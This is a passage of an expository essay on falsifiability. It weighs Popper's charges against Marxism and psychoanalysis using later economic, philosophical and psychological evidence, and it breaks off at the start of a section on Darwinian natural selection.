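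### Growing misery

Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the modern worker was becoming poorer, but real wages in Britain rose considerably over the next fifty years. In 1858, Engels complained in a letter to Marx that English workers were becoming more and more bourgeois, and he connected this with England's exploitation of the rest of the world.

Vladimir Lenin developed this explanation in *Imperialism*, written in 1916. He also wanted to explain why most socialist parties had supported their own governments in the First World War. According to Burawoy, Lenin argued that banks and monopolies in rich countries had more capital than they could invest profitably at home, so they exported it to poorer countries. Some of the extra profit went to a "labour aristocracy" of better-off workers, who therefore had an interest in empire. Once the great powers had divided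 up the world, they would have to fight wars to redivide it.

Lenin's theory had testable consequences. He expected colonised peoples to fight for independence, which many did, although nationalists with no interest in Marx expected this too. He also thought wars between the leading capitalist countries were inevitable, but those countries have not fought one another since 1945. Burawoy suggests Lenin wrongly assumed that states would always act for their own country's cartels, even after business became international.

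If imperial profits explain why workers became better off, as Lenin argued, workers in countries with little or no empire should not have shared in the improvement. Popper pointed out that they had, for example in Scandinavia. Lenin's theory also implies that the best-paid workers should be the least revolutionary, yet skilled and relatively well-paid metalworkers led mass strikes in Berlin against the First World War. His revision made Marxism more testable in some respects, but did badly on these two tests.

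Other Marxists say that Marx meant relative misery. They have some support in *Capital*, where he wrote that as capital accumulates, the worker's situation must get worse "be his payment high or low". One test is workers' share of national income, which stayed fairly steady in many rich countries for much of the twentieth century and has fallen in many of them since about 1980. The relative version is therefore testable, with mixed results. It stops being testable if its defenders switch to some other kind of misery, such as boredom at work, whenever workers' share of income rises.

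### Two classes

The *Manifesto* also predicted that society would divide into two hostile classes. Many small farmers and shopkeepers did become employees, as Marx expected. But the number of managers, professionals and office workers grew, and these people are hard to place in either class.

Erik Olin Wright, an American Marxist sociologist, proposed that managers occupy "contradictory" positions because they take orders from owners and give orders to workers. A third category like this could protect the prediction from any evidence, since anyone who fits neither class can be put there. Wright, however, used his categories to count people. He and a colleague found signs that the American working class had been growing within individual industries in the 1960s, and they expected this to continue. In 1987 he and Bill Martin reported that in the 1970s the working class had instead shrunk as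 a share of the labour force, and the number of managers and experts had grown faster than before.

One explanation Wright and his coauthor considered for his failed prediction was that companies had moved working-class jobs to other countries. Wright thought of this after seeing the results, but others can test it by counting jobs in those countries. He also published the failure, something Popper accused Marx's followers of refusing to do.

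### Profits and prices

In *Popper's Double Standard of Scientificity in Criticizing Marxism*, Verikukis (2007) reports that the philosopher Richard Hudelson accepted Popper's criticism of Marx's theory of history but argued that it did not affect Marx's economics. This division is reasonable because a claim about how profits behave under capitalism does not depend on what kind of society will come next. But it means the economics needs its own evidence.

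Marx thought that profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost. If *s* is surplus value, *v* is spending on wages and *c* is spending on machinery and materials, the rate of profit is:

*r* = *s* / (*c* + *v*)

Suppose *s*, *v* and *c* are all 100, so the rate of profit is 50 per cent. If capitalists increase *c* to 400 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 20 per cent. But better machinery also lets workers produce more. If *s* rises to 250, the rate of profit is 50 per cent again.

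Marx described the falling rate of profit as a tendency because he recognized several "counteracting" influences, including harder work, cheaper machinery and foreign trade. If he does not say how strong the tendency is, it fits any figures, because a Marxist can attribute every rise in the rate of profit to these influences. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio made the problem worse by proving that if real wages stay the same and capitalists adopt only techniques that reduce their costs, those techniques cannot lower the general rate of profit.

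The economists Deepankar Basu and Panayiotis Manolakos tried to make the tendency testable in *Is There a Tendency for the Rate of Profit to Fall?* (2013). They found a long-run downward trend in American data from 1948 to 2007, using a statistical model that allowed for the counteracting influences. In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (2022), Basu and three colleagues combined data from many countries and found that the world rate of profit fell steeply until 1980 and more gradually after that. The main cause was a fall in output per unit of capital.

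These results could have come out differently, so the claim being tested was falsifiable. But they depend on estimates of the value of all the machinery and buildings in a country, which are hard to make. They also give little support to Marx over his rivals. Adam Smith and David Ricardo had predicted falling profits before him, for different reasons, and many later economists would also expect the return on capital to fall as countries accumulate more of it.

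Economists have tested Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that the value of a product depends on the labour time normally needed to make it. In 1997 Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell used British data from 1984 to calculate the labour that went directly and indirectly into each industry's output. They found a correlation of more than 0.9 between this labour and the total price of the output. The correlation was much weaker when they replaced labour with oil or electricity.

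Andrew Kliman, himself a Marxist economist, objected in 2002 that large industries use more labour and also sell more goods, so the two totals will be correlated whatever determines prices. Suppose three industries use 1, 10 and 100 hours of labour and sell their output for £2, £10 and £300. The correlation is above 0.99, although their output sells for £2, £1 and £3 per hour of labour. Kliman adjusted for the size of industries in American data and found no reliable evidence that labour values influence prices. Cockshott and Cottrell replied that there is no neutral way to measure an industry's size, and that Kliman's adjustment relied on prices.

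Even a genuine correlation between prices and labour values would be weak evidence for Marx's theory, because wages are a large part of most firms' costs and any sensible theory would predict that prices rise with them. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argued that prices differ systematically from labour values. A better test would compare his predictions for those differences with a rival theory's.

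### Explaining institutions by what they do

Marx's theory of history also faces a more general version of Popper's objection. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen interpreted the theory as a set of functional explanations, which explain something by its effects. On his reading, a society has a certain system of ownership because that system helps its productive forces develop, and certain laws and political institutions because they stabilise the system of ownership.

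Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, replied that it is too easy to find some benefit in any institution. A Marxist can say that restricting trade unions raises profits, but also that giving them more rights keeps workers content and protects capitalism in the long run. Elster thought that an effect can explain an institution only if some mechanism lets the effect sustain the institution. Natural selection is such a mechanism in biology. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay for the London Review of Books, he proposed instead to find the causes of people's beliefs and desires, use those beliefs and desires to explain their actions, and then work out the combined effect of those actions.

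Cohen agreed that there must be a mechanism but denied that we need to know what it is. Suppose factories grow in every industry where larger factories would be cheaper to run, and only in those industries. We would have good reason to think they grow because size reduces costs, even if we did not know whether their owners had planned this or competition had driven smaller factories out of business.

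Cohen's argument implies that to support the claim that an institution exists because it is useful, we must look at cases where it would not have been useful and check whether it is absent there. Showing that existing institutions have benefits is not enough. Elster could still object that something else might cause both the institution and the conditions in which it is useful. Knowing the mechanism is often the best way to rule that out.

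Such comparisons are possible in history, though difficult. From the sixteenth century onwards, landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom while English farmers hired more wage labourers. If wage labour would have made eastern European farming more productive, the tightening of serfdom counts against Cohen's theory, unless he can say how long an inefficient system may last. A limit of fifty years would make the theory testable, but "eventually" would not. Cohen later wrote that he was not sure how to tell whether Marx's theory of history was true.

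### Lakatos and Burawoy on the record

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) did not think Marxists were unusual in refusing to say what would make them give up their theory. He suspected that some of Newton's followers would have been just as puzzled by the question. Verikukis makes a similar complaint about Popper's own approach to social science, which assumes that people act appropriately in the situations they face. Popper admitted that this was not always true, but he advised social scientists to keep the assumption and revise their description of the situation when a prediction failed.

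Lakatos asked whether Marxism had ever successfully predicted a surprising new fact, and answered, "Never!" It had wrongly predicted that poverty would grow, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most advanced country, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts with each other. Uprisings broke out in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and the Soviet Union and China later became enemies. Marxists explained all these failures, but according to Lakatos they devised every explanation after the event. He therefore considered Marxism a degenerating research programme.

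Burawoy uses Lakatos's own standards to argue that this account is inaccurate. He thinks Marxism has several branches, which critics should judge separately. In *Marxism without micro-foundations*, he writes that the two main anomalies these branches had to deal with were the survival of capitalism and the passivity of its workers. He considers Soviet Marxism the most degenerate branch, because the state did not allow theorists to work independently. His examples of progress include Trotsky and Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary who warned in 1918 that without elections and a free press the Russian Revolution would end in rule by bureaucrats.

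Another of his examples is the Italian Communist Antonio Gramsci. Gramsci argued that capitalists in western Europe ruled partly by consent, with the help of schools, churches, parties and unions, so a sudden attack on the state would fail there although it had succeeded in Russia. His argument explained a failure that had already happened, but it also implied that capitalism would remain stable wherever such organisations were strong. That implication is testable as long as people measure the organisations' strength without considering whether a revolution has occurred.

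Lakatos was wrong to say that Marxists devised all their explanations afterwards, since Trotsky published his account of a Russian revolution in 1906. But Burawoy's examples are weaker than they look. Many liberals would have agreed with Luxemburg that a state without elections or a free press would end up under the control of its officials, so her correct prediction gives little support to Marxism in particular. A movement with many branches will also usually include someone who turns out to be right, and choosing that person afterwards overstates how well the movement predicted events, just as choosing the best version of a flexible theory does. A fair assessment would also count the failed forecasts of every branch.

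Later events in Russia fit one forecast that Burawoy quotes. Trotsky wrote in 1936 that if the Soviet dictatorship fell and no new socialist government replaced it, capitalism would return and industry and culture would decline catastrophically. After Burawoy published his article in 1990, the Russian economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent over the decade. Poland also returned to capitalism, but by 1996 it was producing more than it had in 1989, so the decline was not a general consequence of returning to capitalism.

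Not all of Marx's followers tried to save his theory. Eduard Bernstein, a close associate of Engels, concluded in the 1890s that capitalism was not heading for collapse and that socialists should pursue gradual reform. Burawoy observes that Bernstein did what Popper recommends, but says he started a different research programme by giving up Marx's central claims. This makes Popper's charge hard to judge, because if people stop counting as Marxists when they accept that Marx was refuted, the remaining Marxists will always be those who did not.

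Popper's description therefore fits some Marxists well, including Kautsky and the official theorists of the Soviet Union. It does not fit Trotsky in 1906, Wright, or the economists who measure profit rates. Their claims were falsifiable, and some were false. The hardest claim to test is still the one they inherited from Marx, that capitalism will one day give way to socialism, because it has no date.

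### The argument from class interest

Popper wrote that Marxists, besides attributing disagreement to class interest, usually accused critics of failing to understand dialectic or of being traitors. For example, according to Verikukis, official Soviet replies to Popper described him as an apologist for bourgeois democracy and a propagandist for imperialism.

The claim that people's economic interests influence their beliefs is reasonable and testable. A sociologist could ask whether factory owners reject Marxism more often than factory workers with similar education, or whether people change their minds about it after inheriting a business. But the results would not show whether Marx was right about wages or profits. A factory owner who denies that profits are falling has an interest in doing so, but may still be right. Similarly, Engels's partnership in a Manchester cotton firm does not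 refute his views.

Opposition from the rich is also poor evidence for Marxism. Marx's theory leads us to expect owners to reject a doctrine that calls for taking their property, but so does almost any other theory of human behaviour.

A further difficulty is that many workers reject Marxism too. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács offered an explanation in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). According to Burawoy, Lukács held that capitalism makes social relations look like fixed objects, so workers see only fragments of society. Lukács used "class consciousness" to mean what workers would think if they could see society as a whole, rather than what they actually thought.

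If a Marxist attributes owners' disagreement with Marxism to their interests and workers' disagreement to a distorted view of society, nobody's disagreement can count against the theory. This defence follows from the Marxist account of how capitalism affects people's beliefs, so Marxists would not have added it after a failed prediction. They could make that account testable by saying which workers should see society more clearly, such as those who have taken part in a long strike. They could then check whether those workers become more sympathetic to Marxism than others who held the same views beforehand.

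## Is psychoanalysis untestable, or has it been tested and failed?

Freud held that people push some wishes and memories out of consciousness because they find them unbearable, a process he called repression. He thought this material stays active and comes out indirectly in dreams, slips of the tongue and the symptoms of neurosis, a group of disorders that included hysteria, phobias and obsessions. In psychoanalytic treatment, patients say whatever comes to mind, and the analyst tries to infer what they have repressed.

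Popper accepted that Marxism had once been testable, but he denied that psychoanalysis ever had been. Adolf Grünbaum's *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* quotes Popper's 1974 statement that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers". Grünbaum, who had corrected Popper about the contraction hypothesis, thought this was plainly wrong. He argued that parts of Freud's theory are easy to test and that its real weakness is a lack of good evidence.

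### Opposite signs of the same wish

Freud described several things that can happen to a forbidden wish. A person may repress it, or sublimate it in something respectable such as art. In reaction formation, the person adopts the opposite attitude, as when a boy who resents his baby sister becomes exaggeratedly tender towards her. Freud also thought that people often love and hate the same person, which psychoanalysts call ambivalence. An analyst who suspects that a man hates his father can therefore find support both in the man's quarrels with his father and in his devotion to him.

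Most people have met someone whose politeness hides dislike, so none of this is absurd. But Freud gave no general rule for predicting which of these things will happen. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper cited the psychoanalyst Siegfried Bernfeld, who wrote that psychoanalysis can predict that a man will either repress or sublimate, but not which.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made the complaint more precise in 1959. Von Eckardt (1983) explains in *Adolf Grünbaum* that Nagel required people to be able to deduce a theory's consequences before they look at the evidence, and at least some of its terms to be definitely connected to things they can observe. He thought Freud's statements were so loose that nobody could tell whether a supposed consequence followed from them or whether someone had merely associated the two.

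The philosophers Wesley Salmon and John Hospers replied that critics were looking at one act at a time. Unconscious hostility to a father might show itself as quarrels, excessive politeness, trouble with employers or something else, but the list of signs is finite. If a man showed none of them, the analyst would have to conclude that he had no such hostility.

This reply makes the hypothesis falsifiable, provided that analysts write the list down and stop adding to it. But a long list weakens the test. Suppose it has ten signs, and a man with no hostility to his father has a 0.3 chance of showing each one, independently of the others. The chance that he shows at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.97. An analyst who finds one of the signs has learned almost nothing, because she would probably have found one even if the man had no hostility to his father.

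### When the patient says no

Analysts also expect patients to fight learning what they have repressed, a reaction Freud called resistance. He wrote that if a highly intelligent patient rejects a suggestion for poor reasons, the bad logic is evidence of a strong motive for rejecting it. In a better-known example from his essay on negation, discussed in e-flux's *Not Mother*, a patient says of a figure in his dream, "It's not my mother", and Freud concludes that it is his mother.

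In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud answered a scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The critic said that analysts treat a patient's agreement as proof that they are right, and his disagreement as resistance, which also proves them right. The paper is about what Freud called constructions, in which the analyst tells the patient about a forgotten piece of his early life. For example, the analyst might tell him that he thought he had his mother to himself until another baby arrived, and that he had mixed feelings towards her from then on.

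Freud admitted that a patient's "No" seldom makes an analyst give up a construction (a conjecture about the patient's forgotten past), but he denied that it counts in the construction's favour. He wrote that a "No" usually comes from resistance and shows only that the construction is incomplete. He was just as wary of a "Yes", since a patient may agree in order to stop the analyst looking further. He thought a "Yes" had value only if the patient then produced new memories that completed and extended the construction.

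Freud relied instead on indirect signs. One was a patient's remark "I've never thought of that", which he took without hesitation as an admission that the analyst was right about the unconscious. Another was a slip of the tongue during a denial. When Freud suggested that one patient thought a fee was too high, the patient meant to say that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but he said "ten shillings", a much smaller sum. Freud also thought that some patients unconsciously resist getting better, and that these patients get worse when the analyst's construction is right.

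According to Freud, a wrong construction leaves the patient unaffected. If nothing further develops, the analyst should conclude that he has made a mistake and admit it at a suitable moment. So Freud did describe a result that would count against a construction, and his critic's summary was unfair to the method he set out in 1937, though fairer to some of his earlier practice. In his 1905 case history of the patient he called Dora, he wrote that if the analyst ignores the patient's "No" and carries on, it soon turns out to mean "Yes".

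Freud's 1937 method still has two serious faults. First, he allowed that a patient who didn't respond might only be reacting late, and he set no limit on how long an analyst should wait. Second, he never showed that false constructions rarely produce new memories and suggestive slips, as the method requires. He called the danger of persuading patients to accept falsehoods "enormously exaggerated" and wrote that he had never done so in his own practice, but he gave only his word as evidence.

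### Anxiety dreams

Popper's most detailed criticism of Freud concerns *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1899), which Popper considered a great achievement. He believed that it contained a real discovery about the unconscious and that Freud's analyses of dreams were basically correct. He objected to how Freud defended the book's central thesis, that every dream fulfils a wish.

Nightmares are the obvious objection to Freud's thesis that dreams fulfil wishes. Freud wrote that there was "no great difficulty" in answering it, because a dream has a manifest content, which the dreamer remembers, and a latent content, which analysis reveals. A dream that is frightening on the surface may therefore fulfil a hidden wish. He changed his thesis slightly to fit, describing a dream as the disguised fulfilment of a repressed wish.

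Popper followed this promise through the book and found that Freud never kept it. Freud first said the anxiety was only superficially attached to the dream's content. He later admitted that some anxiety brings us close to the limit at which the wish-fulfilling purpose of dreams breaks down. Near the end he hinted at an explanation, then decided that anxiety dreams belonged to the psychology of neurosis, not the theory of dreams. He analysed three of them, but suggested only that the first might partly fulfil a wish. Yet in 1909 he added a footnote complaining of the "obstinacy" of readers who still raised the objection.

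Freud also discussed dreams in which something happens that the dreamer does not want. One patient hated the idea of spending the summer near her mother-in-law. After Freud explained his theory to her, she dreamed of travelling to the country with her mother-in-law. Freud concluded that she wished him to be wrong and that the dream fulfilled this wish. He described other patients who had "obliging dreams", which confirmed the analyst's theory because the patients wanted to please him. Popper was willing to believe that both kinds of dream occur. But if a dream that seems to contradict the theory fulfils a wish to refute Freud, and a dream that agrees with it fulfils a wish to please him, neither dream is evidence for the theory.

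Obliging dreams raised a further problem, because they show that an analyst can influence what patients dream. Freud replied that an analysis is like a jigsaw puzzle, and that if every piece fits and the picture makes sense, the analyst knows he has found the only solution. Popper answered that the pieces are elastic. An analyst may squeeze them into place, and an obliging patient may produce new ones to fill the gaps. People who explain history by struggles between races, or by the stars, can also make all their pieces fit.

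Popper sketched another theory that would fit Freud's material equally well. It held that dreams come from conflicts between wishes, or between a wish and whatever threatens to frustrate it. He cited the journal that Captain Robert Scott kept in Antarctica in 1902. Scott's hungry companions dreamed of food almost every night, but in the dreams they never got to eat it. They sat at a full table with their arms tied, or fell over a precipice as they lifted the food to their mouths. Popper owed this idea to Freud and did not press it. He used it to argue that Freud never compared his own theory with a promising alternative.

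There is a strong case that Freud handled criticism badly, but this does not show that his theory had no potential falsifiers. Popper wrote that anxiety dreams "constitute a refutation" of the general claim that dreams are wish-fulfilments, and a claim compatible with everything cannot be refuted. He also noted that in 1923 Freud accepted some dreams of trauma sufferers as genuine exceptions.

### Paranoia, seduction and the Rat Man

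According to von Eckardt, Grünbaum first argued that Popper could not show psychoanalysis to be unfalsifiable with one invented story about a drowning child, because he needed to show that none of the theory's endless consequences could conflict with an observation. Grünbaum's main counterexample was Freud's theory of paranoia, a disorder in which people have delusions, often of persecution.

Freud held that nobody becomes paranoid without repressed homosexuality. In a paranoid man, the thought "I love him" turns into "I hate him", and since he cannot accept this either, it turns into "he hates me". Grünbaum inferred that paranoia should become less common among men as a society becomes more tolerant of homosexuality, since fewer men would need to repress it. It should also have been rarer in ancient societies that accepted sex between men.

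Freud examined a possible counterexample in 1915. A young woman had consulted a lawyer because she believed that a male colleague had arranged for someone to photograph them while they were making love. Freud's theory of paranoia implied that her original persecutor should be a woman, but she did not mention one. He wrote that either the theory was wrong or she was not paranoid and her suspicion was correct. He asked to see her again, and this time she talked about an elderly woman, her superior at work, who reminded her of her mother. She had suspected the man of telling this woman about their affair. Freud decided that the older woman was the original persecutor and that the theory was safe.

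Grünbaum took this case as evidence that Freud recognised what would refute him. Freud did recognise it, and he was right to look for more information before giving up his theory. But most people know some older woman who could stand in for their mother, so Freud was likely to find a suitable candidate in a second conversation whether or not his theory was true. He therefore put the theory at some risk, but much less than he seemed to.

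Popper partly conceded the point about paranoia in a note he added to *Realism and the Aim of Science* in 1980. He accepted that Freud's explanation seems to rule out a paranoid person who is actively homosexual, but he thought this was not part of the basic theory he had criticised. He added that Freud could always say that such a person was not really paranoid, or not fully active. Grünbaum replied that whether a theory is falsifiable does not depend on the excuses its defenders might make. Pera reports in *Le sfide di Grünbaum* that Grünbaum also accused Popper of inventing for Freud the sort of evasion he condemned in others.

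In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum argued that the evidence had refuted the theory. Some people who openly have homosexual relationships are paranoid. Some paranoid patients feel persecuted by a person of the opposite sex without having first felt persecuted by someone of their own sex.

Popper responded to Grünbaum in 1986 with "Predicting overt behavior versus predicting hidden states", a two-page commentary on Grünbaum's book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The distinction in the title matters for the example of paranoia because repressed homosexuality is a hidden state. To test for it, a critic must assume something about how it affects behaviour. Grünbaum assumed that people who act on homosexual desires are not repressing them. A Freudian could reply that they act on some of these desires and repress others.

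Physicists, like psychoanalysts, make claims about things they cannot see, such as the neutrino, and need further assumptions to test those claims. A theory about hidden states is untestable only if its supporters refuse to commit to any such assumption. Freud committed to one in 1915, when he accepted that a paranoid patient's original persecutor must be of the same sex as the patient.

Grünbaum's other examples include the seduction theory. In the mid-1890s, Freud thought that adults develop hysteria because someone sexually abused them as children. He gave this up in 1897, partly because of what it implied about the number of abusers. Hysteria was so common that the number would have to be incredibly high. But Freud later attributed neuroses largely to childhood wishes and fantasies, which are much harder to check. A relative or a doctor might have known about an assault, but nobody else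 can report a fantasy that the patient has forgotten.

The philosopher Clark Glymour found a similar test in Freud's 1909 case history of a patient known as the Rat Man, who had obsessive fears about rats. Freud inferred that the man's father had punished him in early childhood for a sexual offence. The patient's mother remembered a beating, but it was for biting someone. Glymour and Grünbaum concluded that the evidence counted against Freud's view of what causes obsessional neurosis. The case also shows that information from outside the consulting room can correct an analyst's inferences.

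### The tally argument

Grünbaum was at least as critical of Freud as Popper was, for a different reason. Freud's evidence came mostly from what patients told him, and he had to explain why this was not simply the result of suggestion, meaning the analyst's influence on what patients say and believe. He answered in a 1917 lecture that a patient overcomes his conflicts only if the ideas the analyst gives him "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum reconstructed the reasoning, which he named the tally argument, roughly as follows:

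1. Only psychoanalytic treatment can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
2. A patient makes a lasting recovery only if he has this insight.
3. Some patients make a lasting recovery after psychoanalysis.
4. Therefore these patients gained correct insight, and what their analysts told them about the causes of their neuroses was broadly true.

The argument is valid, and it would solve the problem of suggestion. An analyst might persuade a patient of something false, but the false belief would not cure him. The first two premises are also at considerable risk of refutation, because together they imply that nobody makes a lasting recovery from a neurosis without psychoanalysis.

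People recover without psychoanalysis. Freud wrote in 1926 that analysis usually produces, faster and more reliably, an improvement that might have happened by itself in favourable circumstances. Other treatments also work. In 2017 Christiane Steinert and colleagues combined 23 randomised trials, with 2,751 patients, that compared psychodynamic therapy, a modern descendant of psychoanalysis, with other established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The treatments worked about equally well. Cognitive behavioural therapists do not try to uncover repressed childhood wishes, so their patients' recoveries count against the claim that patients must uncover such wishes to recover.

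Without the tally argument, Freud had no general way to separate what patients had repressed from what their analysts had suggested, and suggestion was a real danger. Popper pointed to a passage in Freud's own lectures in which Freud wrote that his patients dreamed mainly of sexual impulses, Adler's of mastery, and those of Wilhelm Stekel, another early analyst, of rebirth. If patients dream what their analyst expects, each analyst will see his theory confirmed daily, even though the three theories cannot all be right.

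Grünbaum added that the evidence would be inadequate even if analysts did not influence their patients. Suppose a patient correctly remembers a frightening event from childhood, and the event resembles his present symptoms. The resemblance does not show that the event caused them, because many people may have had similar experiences without becoming ill. To find out, researchers must compare people who had the experience with people who did not. Von Eckardt gives Grünbaum's example of someone who claims that drinking coffee for two weeks cures colds. Recoveries among coffee drinkers do not support the claim if people who don't drink coffee recover just as often in the same time.

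Successful therapy does not test Freud's theory of what causes neurosis. A patient may improve because time has passed, because he expects to, or because someone has listened to him carefully for a year. Even a treatment that works better than a placebo may not work for the reason its inventor gives. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. A more informative trial would give some patients the interpretations their analysts believed and others equally plausible interpretations their analysts thought were false. If only the first group recovered, that would be evidence that the content of the interpretations mattered.

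Some philosophers thought this discussion misunderstood psychoanalysis. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that it is a form of self-reflection and cannot be a natural science, because a successful patient overcomes causal connections rather than making use of them. Grünbaum replied that this gets Freud's account backwards. If a particular repression is necessary for a neurosis, removing the repression removes the neurosis, so the cure depends on the causal connection just as a cure by antibiotics does. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, he also objected to calling Freud's work a discovery of hidden "meaning". Freud claimed that unconscious motives cause slips of the tongue, and this requires the same kind of evidence as any other causal claim.

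### Cioffi and the cunning subversive

The philosopher Frank Cioffi thought that Popper and Grünbaum were both asking the wrong question. In *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, published on the website Butterflies and Wheels, he points out that a testable doctrine can still be a pseudoscience. Researchers have tested astrologers' claims about star signs and found them false, yet many people regard astrology as the standard example of a pseudoscience.

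Cioffi illustrates his own view with a story he once heard about J. Edgar Hoover, the first director of the FBI. When Hoover had someone's telephone tapped, he supposedly decided in advance to label the person "subversive" if the agents overheard something incriminating and "cunning subversive" if they did not. Hoover's mistake was to treat the lack of incriminating talk as proof of guilt. He could reasonably have gone on suspecting the person, since a spy might be careful on the telephone, but he should have left the question open.

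Cioffi accuses Freud of the same fault. In the Dora case, Freud wrote that sexuality was the key to every neurosis, and added that he never found it otherwise. Cioffi replies that Freud never made clear what finding it otherwise would be like. Freud was entitled to say that he had met no case he could not explain, but he claimed that experience had confirmed his theory. Cioffi reads Popper's story about Adler in the same way, taking the joke about the thousand-and-first case to be aimed more at Adler's claim of new support than at his refusal to give up the theory.

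This is a better diagnosis than Popper's, because it fits both the testable and the untestable parts of psychoanalysis. It also agrees with the probability argument against theories that fit every outcome, which is about how much support a theory has. But Cioffi also accused Freud of bad faith, writing in 1970 that Freud's methods served to avoid refutation. For example, Freud sometimes said that observing children would support his theory, but when the observations were unfavourable he insisted that only trained analysts could judge the evidence.

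Grünbaum answered that Freud had changed his mind in response to evidence, as he did about the seduction theory. Cioffi thought a change of mind counted only if new observations had caused it. Jupp (1977), in *Freud and Pseudo-science*, also argued that Cioffi's most damaging objections were unfounded. Motives are hard to establish from published work, and the charge of unearned confirmation does not depend on them, since even an honest analyst can mistake his skill at explaining cases for evidence.

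Cioffi and Grünbaum disagreed less about the evidence than their arguments suggest. In *Testing Freud*, an interview with Simply Charly, Grünbaum said he had never thought falsifiability was enough to make a theory scientific, since "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable. He preferred to ask whether good evidence supports psychoanalysis, and he thought it did not. Cioffi's remaining objection was the practical one that if the person who proposed a theory misreported how well he had tested it, other people have less reason to spend years testing it themselves.

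### What the experiments found

Pera recalls that Saul Rosenzweig, an American psychologist, sent Freud experimental results that supported his theory of repression. Freud replied that he could not attach much value to such confirmations, because his theory already rested on a wealth of reliable observations. Psychologists went on testing it and found that some of its claims were false, some were partly right and others were still hard to test.

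Many experiments on repression used embarrassment or failure. Typically, students learned some words, took a test, and heard that they had done badly. They then remembered fewer of the words, and their memory recovered when the experimenter explained that the bad result was invented. This looks like repression that lifts once the threat has gone. In 1972 the psychologist David Holmes added a group of students who heard that they had done exceptionally well. Their memory got worse and recovered in the same way. Since people have no reason to repress good news, Holmes concluded that both groups had simply been distracted. In 1990 he reviewed sixty years of research and found no controlled laboratory evidence for repression.

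Two American psychologists, Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg, reviewed the research on Freud's theories in 1977 and again in 1996. They judged his claims separately, and the results were mixed. They found that the traits of Freud's "anal" character (orderliness, stinginess and stubbornness) do tend to occur together, but they found little support for his view that these traits come from toilet training. They also found some evidence for the rivalry in the Oedipus complex. Freud thought that boys develop a conscience mainly out of fear of their fathers, but Fisher and Greenberg did not find this, and a father's warmth seemed to matter more.

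Showing that certain traits go together is easier than finding out what caused them. Parents' memories of how they raised their children are unreliable. Jupp cites a 1963 study that compared parents' recollections with what they had reported at the time. After only three years, the parents made considerable mistakes, and the worst concerned matters such as weaning and toilet training, which are central to a test of Freud's theory. Children also inherit genes from the parents who train them, so a strict parent and a stubborn child may be alike for reasons unrelated to the training.

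Fisher and Greenberg rejected Freud's claim that dreams are disguised wishes. A small experiment from 1958 shows how researchers could test part of it. Freud had written that when he ate salty food in the evening, he dreamed of drinking, and he took this as a simple example of a wish-fulfilling dream. William Dement and Edward Wolpert asked three people to drink nothing for at least 24 hours before going to sleep, on five occasions in total, and woke them to ask about their dreams. Five of the 15 dreams they collected contained something related to drink, but in none of them was the dreamer thirsty or drinking. Three people are too few to settle the question, but the result resembles the dreams of Scott's companions, who saw food and could not eat it.

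The theory of paranoia did better in some experiments. In 1958 Harold Zamansky showed pairs of pictures, many showing a man and a woman, to 20 male patients with paranoid delusions and 20 other male patients with schizophrenia. He told them to judge which picture was larger, and secretly timed how long they looked at each. The paranoid patients looked longer at the men than the other patients did. Fisher and Greenberg counted experiments like this in Freud's favour. But men who believe that other men are plotting against them have a reason to watch men closely, so a rival theory would predict much the same result.

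Psychologists have also tested reaction formation by asking whether men who are hostile to homosexuals are attracted to men. In 1996 Henry Adams and colleagues divided 64 heterosexual men into 35 who scored high on a questionnaire about hostility to homosexuals and 29 who scored low. The men watched sexual videos while a device measured changes in penis size. When the video showed two men, 54 per cent of the hostile group and 24 per cent of the others were clearly aroused. The researchers noted that anxiety might also have caused the difference. In 2013 Cara MacInnis and Gordon Hodson measured attraction by how quickly people responded to pictures and words, and did not find that more prejudiced people were more attracted to their own sex.

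An experiment published in 2023 bears on Freud's general idea that pushing thoughts away makes people ill. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson trained 120 people in 16 countries over three days during the COVID-19 pandemic. About half practised blocking thoughts of events they feared, and the rest practised blocking neutral thoughts. Those who had blocked their fears remembered them less vividly and felt less anxious afterwards, and the fears did not come back more strongly. These results are surprising if suppressed thoughts return as symptoms.

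A Freudian can answer that the volunteers pushed their thoughts away deliberately, whereas repression is unconscious. Freud himself made this distinction, so Freudians did not invent it to explain away the result. But researchers have no agreed way to tell when someone has repressed a thought. Until psychoanalysts provide one, repression, a central part of the theory, will remain much harder to test than Freud's claims about thirst, toilet training or the sex of a persecutor.

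## Can natural selection explain any trait whatever?

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explains how living things came to suit the way they live. Members of a species differ, and some differences help individuals survive and breed. Offspring tend to inherit these differences, so they spread. Biologists have used this idea to explain the eye, the cuckoo's habit of laying eggs in other birds' nests and the human fear of snakes.

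Critics have made three separate charges against explanations by natural selection. Some say that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology, because the fittest are by definition the ones that survive. Others say that the theory would have fitted any history of life. A third group accepts the theory but complains that biologists invent an explanation for each trait and replace it with another if it fails. The first charge is mistaken, the second is true only of the theory in its barest form, and the third is often fair.

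### Popper on Darwinism

In 1974 Popper called Darwinism "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework that helps scientists find testable theories. He did not intend this as an insult, since he thought no other theory gave biologists a rational way to study how bacteria adapt to penicillin.

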